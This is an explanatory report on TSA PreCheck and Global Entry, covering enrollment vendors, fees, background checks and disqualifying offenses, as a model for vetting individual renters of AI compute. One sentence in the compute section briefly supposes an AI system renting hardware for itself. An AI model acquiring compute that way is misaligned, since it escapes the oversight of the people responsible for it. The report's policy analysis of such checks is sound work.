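# Trusted traveler programs as a model for vetting individual users of large-scale compute

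## Trusted traveler programs and the question of vetting compute users

A trusted traveler program checks volunteers in advance and lets those it approves go through security or border processing faster. The United States runs five, and the two largest are TSA PreCheck and Global Entry. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, runs PreCheck at airport checkpoints. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which inspects people arriving from abroad, runs Global Entry. In both, a person submits personal details and fingerprints, the government searches its records, and anyone who passes can use a faster line for about five years.

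Some AI policy researchers want the companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to establish who their customers are. A scheme for individual developers would have to check a stranger once and let the result replace some later scrutiny. Trusted traveler programs already do this for tens of millions of people, so they are a natural place to look for a model.

### PreCheck and Global Entry

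PreCheck began in October 2011 as a perk for frequent fliers on a few airlines, and TSA opened it to general applications in December 2013, according to *Trusted Traveler Programs* (Kolker, 2021), a report for Congress. Only U.S. citizens, U.S. nationals and lawful permanent residents may apply, according to TSA's eligibility page. Private enrollment vendors collect the applicant's data and fee, and TSA decides whom to approve. An approved applicant receives a Known Traveler Number and enters it when booking a flight. Before departure, TSA compares the booking with its list of known travelers. If they match, the passenger can use an expedited lane, where laptops and liquids stay in the bag and belts and light jackets stay on.

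Global Entry is older than PreCheck (CBP started a pilot in 2008) and has stricter requirements, since every applicant must interview with a CBP officer. It is also open to more people. CBP's 2026 toolkit for the travel trade, Trusted Traveler Programs, lists 22 foreign countries and territories whose citizens may join alongside U.S. citizens and permanent residents. A member who lands in the United States can take a selfie in CBP's app, which compares it with the photo on file, then skip the kiosks and go to a separate line where an officer finalizes the entry. Membership includes PreCheck, so a German or Indian citizen who could not apply to PreCheck directly can use its lanes by joining Global Entry.

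PreCheck had about 533,000 members in fiscal year 2014, according to figures TSA gave Kolker. Membership reached 10 million by March 2020 (TSA, 2020), 15 million by 2023 (TSA, 2023) and over 20 million by August 2024 (TSA, 2024). News reports in early 2026 still quoted the 20 million figure. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent of TSA and CBP, had more than 40 million vetted passengers across all its trusted traveler programs in August 2024 (TSA, 2024). For Global Entry, the CBP toolkit lists more than 13.8 million members and over 22.7 million travelers using it in 2025. The second figure must be a count of entries, since it exceeds the membership.

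### Risk-based screening

Both programs rely on risk-based screening, in which an agency gives less scrutiny to people it has reason to think are low risk and more to everyone else. The alternative is uniform screening, which treats all passengers as equally likely to be dangerous. TSA leaned towards uniform screening for most of its first decade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening* (2014), and was limited by floor space, staff and passengers' patience. Uniform screening also drew a security complaint, because screeners who work from a list of prohibited objects will miss whatever the list omits. The box cutters that the September 11 hijackers carried were not on the list.

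The same 2014 analysis splits risk into threat (who might attack), vulnerability (what an attacker could exploit) and consequence (how bad the result would be). Vetting travelers addresses only threat. Reinforced cockpit doors reduce vulnerability, and emergency services reduce consequences, whoever is on the plane. TSA sorts passengers into rough categories (low threat, unknown or elevated threat, and high threat) rather than giving each one a precise probability of being a terrorist, which nobody knows how to calculate. PreCheck lets someone move from "unknown" to "low" by volunteering information.

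The 2001 law that created TSA lets the agency speed up screening for trusted passengers so that screeners can "focus on those passengers who should be subject to more extensive screening," as TSA recounts in the Federal Register (2026). Kolker adds that the benefit should grow with membership, since every traveler who moves into the expedited lane leaves fewer people among whom screeners must look for a threat.

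A toy calculation shows how this is supposed to work. Suppose screeners have 100 units of effort for 100 passengers, and each member needs only half a unit. With 25 members, the other 75 passengers can get about 1.17 units each. With 50 members, the other 50 can get 1.5 units each. If members make up a share *m* of passengers and each takes a fraction *r* of the normal effort, everyone else can get (1 − *mr*)/(1 − *m*) times the normal effort. The half-unit figure is invented, but a 25% share is realistic, because GAO's *Trusted Traveler Programs* (2024), an audit for Congress, reports that nearly 180 million of the nearly 715 million passengers TSA screened in fiscal year 2022 went through PreCheck.

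The security case for trusted traveler programs assumes that members are less dangerous than other passengers and, less obviously, that the agency spends the effort it saves on screening the others. The Congressional Research Service's *Transportation Security* (2025) says PreCheck has made screening more efficient, but that it is unclear whether the program is fully effective at directing resources to unknown or riskier travelers. TSA estimated in 2016 that PreCheck and similar measures saved $110 million a year in screener labor. To the extent that the agency keeps such savings instead of spending them on more screening, other passengers get no extra scrutiny.

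### Joining is voluntary, and members still face screening

People who never apply to PreCheck face no limits on their travel, as TSA says in its Federal Register notice; they go through normal screening. So do the people TSA turns down. This makes errors in the program much more tolerable than they would otherwise be, since refusal by itself costs an applicant time at the airport and leaves the right to fly alone. (A person on the government's No-Fly List cannot board, but that is a separate system which covers members and non-members alike.)

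Members still go through the checkpoint. They receive a lighter form of baseline screening, and TSA can send any member through standard screening at random. TSA warns on its PreCheck page, "No individual is guaranteed expedited screening." It also compares every passenger's name with terrorist watch lists before each flight. Global Entry works in a similar way. Kolker notes that CBP can pull a member aside for a fuller inspection, either at random or because of derogatory information, meaning any record that an agency counts against a person, whether or not anyone has proved it. The random checks matter because an attacker who joins with a clean record to exploit the fast lane cannot count on getting it on the day of the attack.

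In February 2026, during a funding lapse, DHS announced that it would suspend TSA PreCheck and Global Entry so that staff could concentrate on the general traveling public, according to Goillandeau's *DHS suspends TSA PreCheck and Global Entry amid partial government shutdown*. It soon reversed itself on PreCheck, according to CBS News' *Global Entry program restored as DHS shutdown continues*, and it restored the Global Entry lanes on March 11. The suspension was a small demonstration of what membership is worth, since Global Entry members could still enter the country and lost only their faster processing.

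The reason DHS gave is odd, though, if the programs work as advertised, because trusted travelers are supposed to free up officers. The U.S. Travel Association, an industry group, claims in its fact sheet *Suspending Global Entry Won't Save Money It Will Make America Less Secure* (2026) that Global Entry saves CBP officers 300,000 hours a year over 18 million trips, or one minute per trip. That estimate could well be right, but the saving is modest, and the association has an interest in the program.

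### Compute, and why some researchers want to know who rents it

Compute is computing power for training or running AI models. It comes from specialised chips that are expensive and need data centers, so many developers rent them from cloud providers, companies that sell remote use of their computers. A customer opens an account, chooses a number of chips, runs programs on them over the internet and pays for the time. Using one chip for one hour is one GPU-hour. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in FLOP. A provider can estimate an upper limit from the bill: chips × hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × the operations each chip can perform per second. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) uses the broader term "compute provider" for anyone who gives access to computing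 power, and notes that most compute providers are cloud companies.

Know-your-customer (KYC) is a seller's duty or practice of establishing who a customer is before serving them. Lawfare traces the concept to finance, where many countries require banks to vet customers and report suspicious transactions. Egan and Heim proposed that the U.S. government require compute providers to do something similar for customers above a compute threshold. They wrote that U.S. cloud providers at the time were not required to verify a customer's identity before granting access to advanced AI compute.

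Export control is the more immediate reason for wanting this. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a customer who rents a chip never takes delivery of it. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud, and this was discovered only because Reuters journalists went through Chinese procurement documents, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop*. Much larger deals have happened in the open. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion agreement of December 2025 that gives the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips at a Japanese provider, and stresses that such rentals did not break U.S. law as of May 2026. Congress was growing more interested in closing the gap by February 2026, according to the Institute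 for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

The other reason to vet customers is safety. The most capable models have generally needed the most training compute, so a list of the largest customers is also a rough list of who is building the systems that governments worry about. Egan and Heim add, in a footnote, that checking customers could stop an AI system from renting hardware for itself. A provider can also cut off a rental customer at any moment, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

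Opponents of vetting object to its cost and to the risk of surveillance. When the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer (KYC) requirements for cloud companies, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called them costly and burdensome. OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had pushed for such checks, but Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* reported the worry that a careless version could amount to a surveillance program.

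The customers in these examples are a university and a technology company, and the debate over KYC for compute is mostly about organizations. Person-level vetting, which checks a named person rather than a company or an account, has had much less attention. Neither kind of check can replace the other. Corporate records can establish that a firm exists and who owns it, but not which employee holds the password, and a developer working alone has no corporate records.

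### Identity, background and use

It is easy to run together three things that "vetting" might mean.

Trusted traveler programs use fingerprints and passports to establish that a person is who they claim to be. A cloud provider could do much the same with a government ID and a live photo, but it would learn nothing about whether the customer is dangerous.

TSA's background check, which it calls a security threat assessment, searches criminal, immigration, intelligence and regulatory databases for records about a person. A clean result is evidence about the person's past, and its value depends on how closely the offenses in the records are linked to the harm the check is meant to prevent. That link is at least arguable for air travel. It is much less clear whether an old conviction, or the lack of one, predicts anything about how someone will use a cluster of AI chips.

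A check on use looks at what the person is doing. At the airport, the scanner and the X-ray machine provide this check, which limits the harm from vetting mistakes. If TSA admits the wrong person to PreCheck, that person's bag still goes through the machine. Compute has only a partial equivalent. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that cloud providers can monitor and control how much each customer uses, because they need those figures for billing. KYC would add the customer's name. Together, the name and quantity still would not reveal the purpose, since the same number of GPU-hours could go into a model of protein folding or a tool for breaking into computers.

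### No existing proposal for a PreCheck for compute

Nobody appears to have proposed a PreCheck-style program for people who rent compute, or for users of AI systems in general, so the comparison is an analysis rather than an account of an existing plan.

The closest program in operation is OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, in which individual security researchers verify their identity to use model capabilities that ordinary accounts do not get. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, members who do not meet a stricter login requirement from September 1, 2026 fall back to standard access, much as a lapsed PreCheck member returns to the standard line. On an undated project page, *Trusted AI Access Infrastructure*, Jajovo asks whether identity-based access, with review of the intended use and a way to revoke access, could help govern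 restricted AI capabilities. This is still a research question, and like OpenAI's program it concerns AI capabilities rather than chip rental.

Most of the office procedures in trusted traveler programs, such as enrollment, fees, background checks, renewal, removal and the correction of errors, look easy enough to copy in a program for individuals who want a lot of compute. The conditions that lead people to join are harder to copy. Millions of people voluntarily pay for PreCheck because it relieves a burden that every passenger already bears. Cloud customers in 2023 bore no comparable burden, so a voluntary program would have had little to offer them unless ordinary access first became slower, more limited or more closely watched.

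## Private enrollment vendors and what applicants pay

TSA leaves one stage of PreCheck, enrollment, to three private companies: IDEMIA, a biometrics group that has enrolled applicants since 2013; Telos, which handles digital identities for government agencies; and CLEAR, which also sells its own membership for getting to the front of the security line. The choice of vendor affects the price and location of the appointment, but not the membership itself.

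### From the online form to the Known Traveler Number

The applicant picks a vendor and fills in an online form, which TSA estimates can take as little as five minutes. According to its June 2026 notice in the Federal Register, TSA requires a name, date of birth, sex, address, contact details and country of birth, along with images of identity documents and proof of citizenship or immigration status. The applicant then visits one of the vendor's locations, which for CLEAR may be a pod at an airport. Telos has locations in more than 500 Office Depot and OfficeMax stores, according to its *Fly through the airport with faster, easier security screening*.

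At the appointment, which should take about ten minutes, a vendor employee copies the applicant's documents, takes fingerprints and a photo, and collects the fee. The vendor then sends the data to the government and has no further role in the application.

According to TSA's page about enrollment providers, vendors submit data to both TSA and the FBI, but according to the Federal Register notice, TSA itself forwards the fingerprints. Either way, the FBI compares the prints with its records and returns the results to TSA. TSA searches the other databases, makes the decision and notifies the applicant, usually 3 to 60 days after receiving the application. An approved applicant gets a Known Traveler Number. The vendor also learns the outcome, since TSA (2021) lists communicating results to vendors among its costs in its report on how it calculates the fee.

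The enrollment vendor's employee must confirm that the person at the counter matches the documents, and TSA's later searches depend on the employee doing this correctly. The vendor never evaluates anyone's criminal record.

TSA is also adding an optional second round of enrollment on a phone. A member who wants a MyTSA PreCheck ID, a mobile identity document for use at checkpoints, submits a full name, date of birth, Known Traveler Number and selfie. TSA verifies the member's identity and PreCheck status, issues the ID and deletes the selfie. The member then enters the departure airport in the app within 24 hours of a flight. The ID also lets members opt in to Touchless ID, which compares a live photo taken at the checkpoint with photos the government already holds, such as a passport photo.

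Since 2025, PreCheck members can choose to have TSA share their original fingerprints with CBP for a Global Entry application. Both agencies can therefore use fingerprints from one visit to an office-supply store to make separate decisions.

### Global Entry enrollment without a vendor

Global Entry applicants deal with CBP from start to finish. They apply on CBP's website and pay CBP when they submit the form. Officers at a vetting center run the applicant's details through 21 data systems, according to the DHS inspector general's 2019 audit, *CBP's Global Entry Program Is Vulnerable to Exploitation*. If the applicant seems eligible, CBP conditionally approves the application and the applicant books an interview at an enrollment center. At some airports, people arriving from abroad can do the interview on the spot. The interviewing officer confirms the applicant's identity, checks travel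 documents and fingerprints, and resolves any questions the vetting center raised.

CBP interviews applicants after the first search of their records, whereas a PreCheck applicant meets the vendor's employee before TSA has searched anything. A CBP officer can therefore ask about a possible match to an old arrest, while the vendor's employee has no findings to ask about and no authority to act on the answers.

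CBP's method takes up officers' time. When the agency proposed new fees in 2020, many commenters complained about long waits for interviews. CBP replied in its final rule, *Harmonization of the Fees and Application Procedures for the Global Entry* (2024), that a pilot of remote interviews would reduce the backlog. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), the part of IDEMIA that enrolls PreCheck applicants, advertises next-day appointments at most of its 500 or more centers, which suggests that hiring shop staff to take fingerprints is easier than finding more border officers.

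### Registered Traveler, an earlier private program

TSA once gave companies a much larger role. It announced the Registered Traveler program in 2004, and in 2005–2006 it enlisted private firms to enroll members and staff dedicated lanes (Beckner, 2015, *Risk-Based Security and the Aviation System*). In November 2006, TSA set fees for the pilot in *Registered Traveler Interoperability Pilot Fees* (2006), including a charge for the service providers' key personnel.

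CLEAR, the most active company, reached 20 airports and more than 200,000 members before it went bankrupt in 2009 and immediately stopped operating. The brand later returned to a few airports and is now one of the three PreCheck vendors.

A similar bankruptcy today would do less damage. Registered Traveler members had bought access to lanes that a company staffed, so they lost access when it closed. TSA runs the PreCheck lanes and keeps the list of members, who can renew with any vendor. If Telos closed, its customers' Known Traveler Numbers should still work.

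TSA considered handing more of the work to companies again between 2013 and 2015. In January 2013 it asked industry whether commercial products could "accurately assess risk to the transportation system" and prescreen passengers. It decided in March 2014 not to test such products live, according to Beckner. In September 2014 its administrator, John Pistole, announced a new initiative for private vetting. Under TSA's draft plan, companies would have validated applicants' identities and examined their criminal histories before passing them on. The companies now collect the data, and TSA does the background check.

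### The slow arrival of competition

PreCheck opened to applicants in December 2013 with a single vendor, Morpho, which later became IDEMIA. In the TSA Modernization Act of October 2018, Congress told TSA to add at least two vendors through "other transaction agreements", as TSA (2024) explains in a notice about fees. These agreements let the vendor choose its own prices and services, whereas TSA sets the vendor's fee under an ordinary contract. TSA signed agreements with IDEMIA, Telos and CLEAR in 2020. IDEMIA had also won the renewed contract in 2019, so it now has both a contract and an agreement.

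In a July notice, TSA (2021) expected the new vendors to open by the end of that year. In November 2022, TSA still described IDEMIA as the current enrollment provider. According to TSA, CLEAR opened at the Orlando, Sacramento and Newark airports in April 2024, five and a half years after Congress passed the law, and by then members could also renew with Telos.

The pandemic probably explains some of the delay, because the companies signed in the year that air travel collapsed, a bad time to build a network of enrollment counters. But TSA (2021) wrote in its September fee notice that PreCheck enrollment had "recovered significantly" by that summer, so the pandemic is a weak explanation for the delay in 2022 and 2023.

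Preparation and approval seem more likely causes for those years. A new vendor had to equip and staff its locations and build systems to collect and send fingerprints securely, and TSA had to approve its platform and procedures. TSA also imposes what it calls strict requirements on data privacy and security. These steps are reasonable for a company that handles fingerprints and passports, but the company earns no money from them until it opens. A compute program that plans to use several competing vendors should probably expect to have only one in its first years.

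### Current prices and how the fee divides

In July 2026 a first TSA PreCheck application cost $76.75 with IDEMIA, $79.95 with CLEAR and $85 with Telos, according to Chase's *How much does TSA PreCheck® cost*. From each fee, TSA takes $42.75, the FBI takes $11.25 for checking fingerprints, and the vendor keeps the rest. The renewal prices below come from CLEAR, from Telos' *Is TSA PreCheck Worth It* (2026) and, for IDEMIA, from Capital One's *How much does TSA PreCheck® cost*.

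| Vendor | First application | Vendor's share of it | Online renewal | In-person renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEMIA | $76.75 | $22.75 | $58.75 | $66.75 |
| CLEAR | $79.95 | $25.95 | $69.95 | $79.95 |
| Telos | $85.00 | $31.00 | $69.95 | $58.75 |

The vendor's share is the total minus $54, on the assumption that TSA and the FBI have not changed their charges since the notice of November 2024. It has to cover premises, staff, equipment and computer systems, so it says little about profit. (Telos's in-person renewal really is cheaper than its online one. Capital One gives $70 for both, which was also the price on TSA's page in March 2025.)

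The original fee in 2013 was also $85, but TSA divided it differently, with $14.50 going to the FBI and $70.50 covering TSA and the vendor together. In 2021, TSA separated its own part so that vendors could compete on the rest. Vendors may also sell memberships shorter than five years, but they must still send TSA the full $42.75, so a one-year membership could never be very cheap.

The vendors' prices differ most on renewals. The FBI waives its $11.25 fee if a member renews before expiry and stays with the same vendor, because it already has the fingerprints. IDEMIA's contract requires it to pass this saving on to the customer, and its online renewal price has fallen from $70 to $58.75. CLEAR and Telos may keep the saving. Without the FBI fee, an online renewal at $69.95 leaves the vendor $27.20, which is more than CLEAR gets from a first application, and the vendor doesn't have to take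 fingerprints. TSA said in 2021 that over 95% of renewing members used the online option.

The rule also favors the incumbent, IDEMIA, because a member who switches vendors triggers a new FBI charge that either the member or the new vendor must pay. Neither rival had started by mid-2021, when IDEMIA had already reached 11 million enrollments, according to Biometric Update's *New service bundles with PreCheck biometrics enrollment expected from Clear, Telos, Idemia*.

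Competition has not clearly lowered prices. IDEMIA cut its first-time fee from $85 to $78 in November 2022, when TSA still described it as the current provider, though it may have been preparing for other vendors to enter. CLEAR's fee has risen from $77.95 in March 2025 to $79.95. Because $54 of every first-time fee is fixed, vendors can compete over only $20 to $30, and they seem to compete at least as much on location and extras.

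Some applicants pay less. Military spouses get $25 off, and surviving family members and certain disabled veterans enroll free, according to a July announcement by IDEMIA Public Security (2026). In May 2026, a promotion took $20 off for people aged 30 and under, bringing IDEMIA's price to $56.75. If IDEMIA bore the whole discount, it kept $2.75 per person. IDEMIA announced the offer as part of a TSA campaign but did not say who was paying for it.

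### Where TSA's $42.75 comes from

TSA calculated its share from a five-year budget drawn up in September 2021. It expected to start with $89 million, spend $774.7 million and finish with a reserve of about $60 million, so it needed to raise $745.6 million from applicants. TSA divided that amount by the 17,441,352 applications it forecast over the period, including renewals, to get $42.75 per application.

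TSA budgeted a very small share of the money, $65.1 million or $3.73 per application, for the federal staff who vet applicants and adjudicate results. It budgeted $376.3 million, or $21.57 per application, for technology, excluding the federal staff who manage it. TSA also set aside $74 million for "innovation", such as research on the enrollment and airport experience, and $19 million for marketing.

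The fee is this low because millions of people share the cost of the systems. A program for individual compute users would have far fewer applicants. If it needed the same technology budget for 100,000 applicants, that item alone would cost each of them about $3,760. The true figure would surely be much lower, since a small program could borrow existing systems and TSA says its own costs can shrink somewhat with demand. Still, PreCheck's $43 is not a reliable estimate of what it would cost to vet someone in a smaller program.

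TSA's enrollment forecast now looks too low. It expected about 10.6 million new enrollments in five years, but membership grew by roughly 10 million in the first three. The fee cannot legally exceed the program's cost, and TSA must review it at least every two years, yet TSA left it at $42.75 in its November 2024 notice. Costs may well have risen along with membership. By then TSA was also using the fee to expand Touchless ID, so whether members overpay depends partly on whether they should fund checkpoint improvements as well as their own background checks.

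### Global Entry's rise to $120

The Global Entry fee went from $100 to $120 on October 1, 2024. CBP's main reason was that the old fees no longer covered the cost of its trusted traveler programs. It also wanted a single price for Global Entry (air arrivals), SENTRI (the Mexican border) and NEXUS (the Canadian border). All three use the same application and vetting, and CBP had noticed families choosing between them on price. Under the new rule, children under 18 pay nothing if a parent or guardian is a member or applies at the same time.

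CBP's $120 fee pays for the application website, the FBI's fingerprint fee, the enrollment centers and the vetting. CBP charges new and renewing members the same because, it says, their applications generally cost the same to process and a renewal discount would make new members subsidize existing ones. TSA's vendors can renew memberships online, which gives them a reason to price renewals differently.

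CBP received 38 comments on the proposal. One person suggested a fee of $500, which CBP rejected as higher than its costs could justify. Another asked for help for low-income NEXUS applicants. CBP did not adopt an income-based discount, answering that fee-funded programs have to recover their costs and that the exemption for children already helped families.

The inspector general's audit casts some doubt on the claim of insufficient revenue. In fiscal years 2016 and 2017, CBP collected an average of $126 million a year in Global Entry application fees and legally committed an average of $89 million a year to the program. The fee was still $100 then, and it was already bringing in an average of $37 million a year more than CBP committed. CBP can carry unspent fees over to later years.

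The gap between fees collected and obligations is weaker evidence of overcharging than it seems. Members pay once and CBP then vets them for five years, so a growing program collects money well before spending it. The obligations may also leave out some shared costs. CBP based the new fee on a later study, by which time several years had passed that the audit did not cover. Still, the gap was large enough that an applicant could fairly ask what happened to the balance.

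### Complaints about the fees

Neither TSA nor CBP refunds the fee when it refuses an applicant, and TSA says the law requires its fee to be non-refundable. A refused Global Entry applicant loses $120, and a refused PreCheck applicant loses up to $85. Keeping the fee seems harsh, particularly when the refusal rests on an error, but the government does the work whatever it decides, and a refused application probably takes more work than a clean one. Refunds would also give an agency a financial reason to approve applicants, because it would keep the fee only if it approved them.

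Bundling is a newer issue. TSA's July 2021 notice let vendors add other services or incentives to the PreCheck fee, such as discounts on travel products. CLEAR now sells a five-year PreCheck membership with a year of CLEAR+, its own line-skipping service, for $219, according to The Points Guy's *Travelers can enroll in TSA PreCheck through Clear*. A year of CLEAR+ alone costs $219, so PreCheck is effectively free for someone who already wanted CLEAR+. CLEAR+ renews at the standard rate after the first year, so a customer who kept it for all five years would pay $1,095 at current prices, compared with $79.95 for PreCheck alone.

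Applicants don't have to buy the bundle, and PreCheck and CLEAR+ remain separate programs with separate applications. The concern is that a government program is helping a company find customers for an unrelated subscription. CLEAR can afford to give PreCheck away because it expects to make the money back on CLEAR+, and a vendor with nothing else to sell could not match that offer.

Fraudulent websites are a more ordinary problem. In 2022, TSA warned applicants to make sure they were on a government site, to avoid fakes and unnecessary fees. That advice is harder to follow now that three companies advertise PreCheck on their own commercial pages. A request from an unfamiliar company for a passport number and $85 used to be a good reason for suspicion, but it may now come from a legitimate vendor such as Telos.

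The suspension of Global Entry closed its lanes for 17 days in February and March 2026. Wagenberg (2026), in *TSA PreCheck & Global Entry*, argues that withdrawing a benefit people have paid for could violate due process and might support claims for breach of contract. He concedes that the government is probably immune from most such suits, and he wants Congress to provide refunds or extensions. The closure lasted just under 1% of a five-year membership, which is worth about $1 of each member's $120 fee, or roughly $14 million across more than 13 million members.

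Senator Jacky Rosen (2026) made a different objection in a letter to the Secretary of Homeland Security. She wrote that members' fees fund both programs, so a lapse in appropriations was no reason to close them. This is right about enrollment but less clear about the lanes. CBP says the $120 fee covers only the costs of the application process. If so, the salaries of the officers who staff the lanes must come from other funds.

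### Whether frequent flyers should pay at all

Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies aviation security, thinks the government should give frequent flyers PreCheck for free. He and two graduate students compared the labor and equipment costs of standard and expedited screening, and found that waiving the $85 fee would pay for itself if enrollees averaged six round trips a year (Touchstone, 2016, *TSA could save money by waiving PreCheck fees for frequent travelers*). The savings would build up over the first five years and continue after that. Jacobson left out the time passengers save, which he thought could be worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year to the economy.

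A member who takes six round trips a year goes through 12 screenings annually, or 60 over a five-year membership. Dividing $85 by 60 suggests that the government saves about $1.42 each time a member uses the expedited lane. At that rough rate, someone who takes one round trip a year saves the government only about $14 in five years, which is why the proposal covers frequent flyers and not everyone.

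The calculation depends on the waiver bringing in people who would not otherwise have joined. If a frequent flyer was going to pay anyway, the government gives up $85 and gets nothing. If half of those who took up the offer would have paid, each new member costs the government $170 and has to fly 12 round trips a year to cover it. This is a serious problem for the proposal because the people who fly most also have the most reason to pay. Beckner thought PreCheck had probably already enrolled many of them by early 2015, although Jacobson could reply that enrollment was still far behind projections at the end of 2016.

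Expedited processing can save an agency time without saving it money. A commenter on the Global Entry rule made an argument similar to Jacobson's, asking CBP to keep its fee at $100 because of the savings from expedited processing. CBP agreed that the savings exist but said it uses the time for other work, such as trade and border security, so they never appear in its budget. A waiver requires money to replace the lost fees. TSA could find it by cutting screening staff, but that would somewhat weaken the program's security purpose.

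The argument for user funding is that members get a private benefit, so they should pay for it, and people who rarely fly should not have to. Congress took this view in 2005 when it told DHS to charge fees for registered traveler programs. Fees also give the program some independence from the annual budget, and TSA tries to keep half a year's operating costs in reserve in case of interruptions.

Fee income depends on demand, though, and demand can fall sharply. Between April 2020 and March 2021 TSA took in $65 million less than it had expected, while its operating costs during the pandemic fell by only about $20 million. Fees also work badly when people can get the same benefit without paying. In 2014 about 45% of U.S. air travelers received expedited screening, though only some 800,000 people had enrolled directly by January 2015. TSA had given many of the others expedited screening based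 on its own risk rules or officers' decisions at the checkpoint. Beckner warned that travelers who often got PreCheck for free might see no reason to buy it.

A compute program would face the same problem from the start. If few people paid for vetting, the government or the cloud companies would have to cover the cost.

### What vendors gain from

A vendor earns its share for each application it collects, whether or not TSA approves the applicant, so it seeks more applications through pop-up events, discounts and counters in busy places. This generally suits TSA, which wants more low-risk travelers in the program and has its own marketing budget. The vendor has no say in approvals, though it would prefer them because a refused applicant will not renew in five years.

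The vendor controls the appointment. It makes more money if its staff process more people in a day, and the easiest step to rush is comparing a face with a document. TSA relies on its contract terms and its approval of each vendor's procedures to prevent this. Rushed checks would be hard to detect from the outside because a careless check produces the same file as a careful one.

The incentive is small, because IDEMIA makes $22.75 from a new applicant and nothing from the applicant's later flights. A cloud company that enrolled its own customers would have a much larger incentive. It might charge a similar enrollment fee, but it could also earn thousands or millions of dollars by renting chips to an approved customer.

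## The background check and the decision to admit

After the vendor submits a PreCheck application, TSA runs its security threat assessment through an automated system. According to GAO, the assessment draws on the terrorism watchlist and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, which shows open warrants and other criminal records. TSA also checks citizenship and immigration status in the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements database and searches two fingerprint systems, which can reveal a record under another name.

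TSA employees called adjudicators review the results and decide whether to admit the applicant. If an applicant seems to match someone on the watchlist, TSA's intelligence office investigates, and the adjudicators can refuse the applicant based on its findings.

The criminal records have gaps, particularly for state and local offenses. Adjudicators told GAO that a database may show an arrest but not whether a court convicted the person, acquitted them or dismissed the case. They look for the outcome in court records and in LexisNexis, a commercial records service. When that fails, the applicant has to supply the documents, because TSA generally doesn't ask courts or police for them.

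### The offenses that rule an applicant out

The crimes that bar someone from PreCheck are public. TSA's *Disqualifying Offenses Factors* divides them into three parts.

Part A covers felonies that disqualify a person permanently, including espionage, treason, terrorism, murder, bomb threats and the unlawful possession or sale of explosives.

Part B covers felonies that temporarily disqualify a person, such as robbery, arson, kidnapping, rape, bribery, smuggling, drug dealing, weapons offenses and fraud (but not welfare fraud or passing bad checks). They count if the applicant was convicted within seven years before applying or left prison within five years before applying.

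Part C covers anyone who is wanted or under indictment for a felony listed in Part A or Part B. It applies until the authorities lift the warrant or a court dismisses the indictment.

The two periods in Part B run separately, and either is enough to disqualify an applicant. For someone convicted of robbery in January 2019 and released from prison in January 2023, the seven years from conviction ended in January 2026, but the five years from release last until January 2028. If a prison term starts at conviction and lasts more than two years, the person can't join until five years after release.

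Nearly the same list appears in a federal regulation, 49 CFR 1572.103, which TSA uses for other groups. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gives the seven-year and five-year periods, which were unchanged in a copy checked in December 2025. Those clauses refer to applications for the Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC), a card that port workers need, and don't mention PreCheck. In the Federal Register (2014), TSA described its PreCheck checks as "very similar" to those for TWIC and for drivers who carry hazardous materials. The list seems to reflect judgments about dockworkers and truck drivers at least as much as any finding about airline passengers, which probably explains why fraudulent entry into a seaport can disqualify someone from PreCheck.

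PreCheck is stricter than the worker programs in one way. Workers and drivers can ask TSA to waive eight of the twelve permanently disqualifying offenses, including murder, while PreCheck has no waivers, according to the Georgia Department of Driver Services' *TWIC, HME and TSA*. TSA could therefore clear a man with a decades-old murder conviction to work in a port but could not approve him for PreCheck. Someone refused a TWIC can lose a job, while someone refused PreCheck only has to go through standard airport screening, so there is a much better reason to consider individual cases for a TWIC.

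### TSA's discretion beyond the list

An applicant with no offense on the list can still be refused. TSA may refuse someone with an extensive criminal history, a conviction for a serious crime that the list omits, or more than 365 consecutive days in prison. It may also refuse someone for breaking transportation security rules, such as by threatening a flight crew, or because of information from Interpol or "any other information relevant to determining applicant eligibility". Involuntary commitment to a psychiatric hospital disqualifies an applicant outright, and TSA mentions no time limit on this disqualification.

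When TSA announced the program in 2013, it wrote that eligibility was within its "sole discretion". This wording formally allows the agency to refuse almost anyone it considers a risk.

TSA seems to use this power sparingly. Between October 2019 and March 2023, it refused about 7,400 applicants, or 0.06% of those it decided on, and removed about 6,600 members. According to GAO, more than 99% of these refusals and removals were for disqualifying criminal offenses. Some of those offenses could be serious crimes outside the published list, so the figure doesn't show that TSA followed the list 99% of the time. The low refusal rate is only weak evidence that the check is lax, because anyone can read the list before paying the non-refundable fee, and people who know they would fail presumably don't apply.

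### How CBP vets a Global Entry applicant

Under 8 CFR 235.12 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022), a person is ineligible if CBP, "at its sole discretion", decides that they present a potential risk of terrorism or crime or are "otherwise not a low-risk traveler". The regulation lists seven reasons an applicant may fail. One is an arrest for any criminal offense in any country, with or without a conviction. Others include breaking any customs, immigration or agriculture rule, being under investigation by a law enforcement agency, and giving false or incomplete information. The last is a catch-all for anyone who "cannot satisfy CBP of his or her low-risk status".

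To apply this standard, officers search the 21 data systems listed by DHS OIG, the department's inspector general. Besides criminal records, the systems cover airline reservations, visa files, seized property, foreign students' enrollment, and lost and stolen passports. The count somewhat overstates their variety, because one is an interface that gathers data from elsewhere and another, which holds border crossings, runs on the same platform as TECS, CBP's main store of records for border inspections.

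An officer reviews each potential match and records the result on a Risk Assessment Worksheet, using one of four labels. "Positive-relevant" means that the record appears to belong to the applicant and could disqualify them. "Inconclusive" means that the officer can't tell whose record it is. In both cases, an officer at the enrollment center investigates further and makes the final decision. "Positive-irrelevant" means that the record appears to be the applicant's but doesn't matter, and "false match" means that it appears to be someone else's. Nobody at the enrollment center reviews matches with these two labels, so if the first officer applies either one by mistake, the match can miss the second review it should have had.

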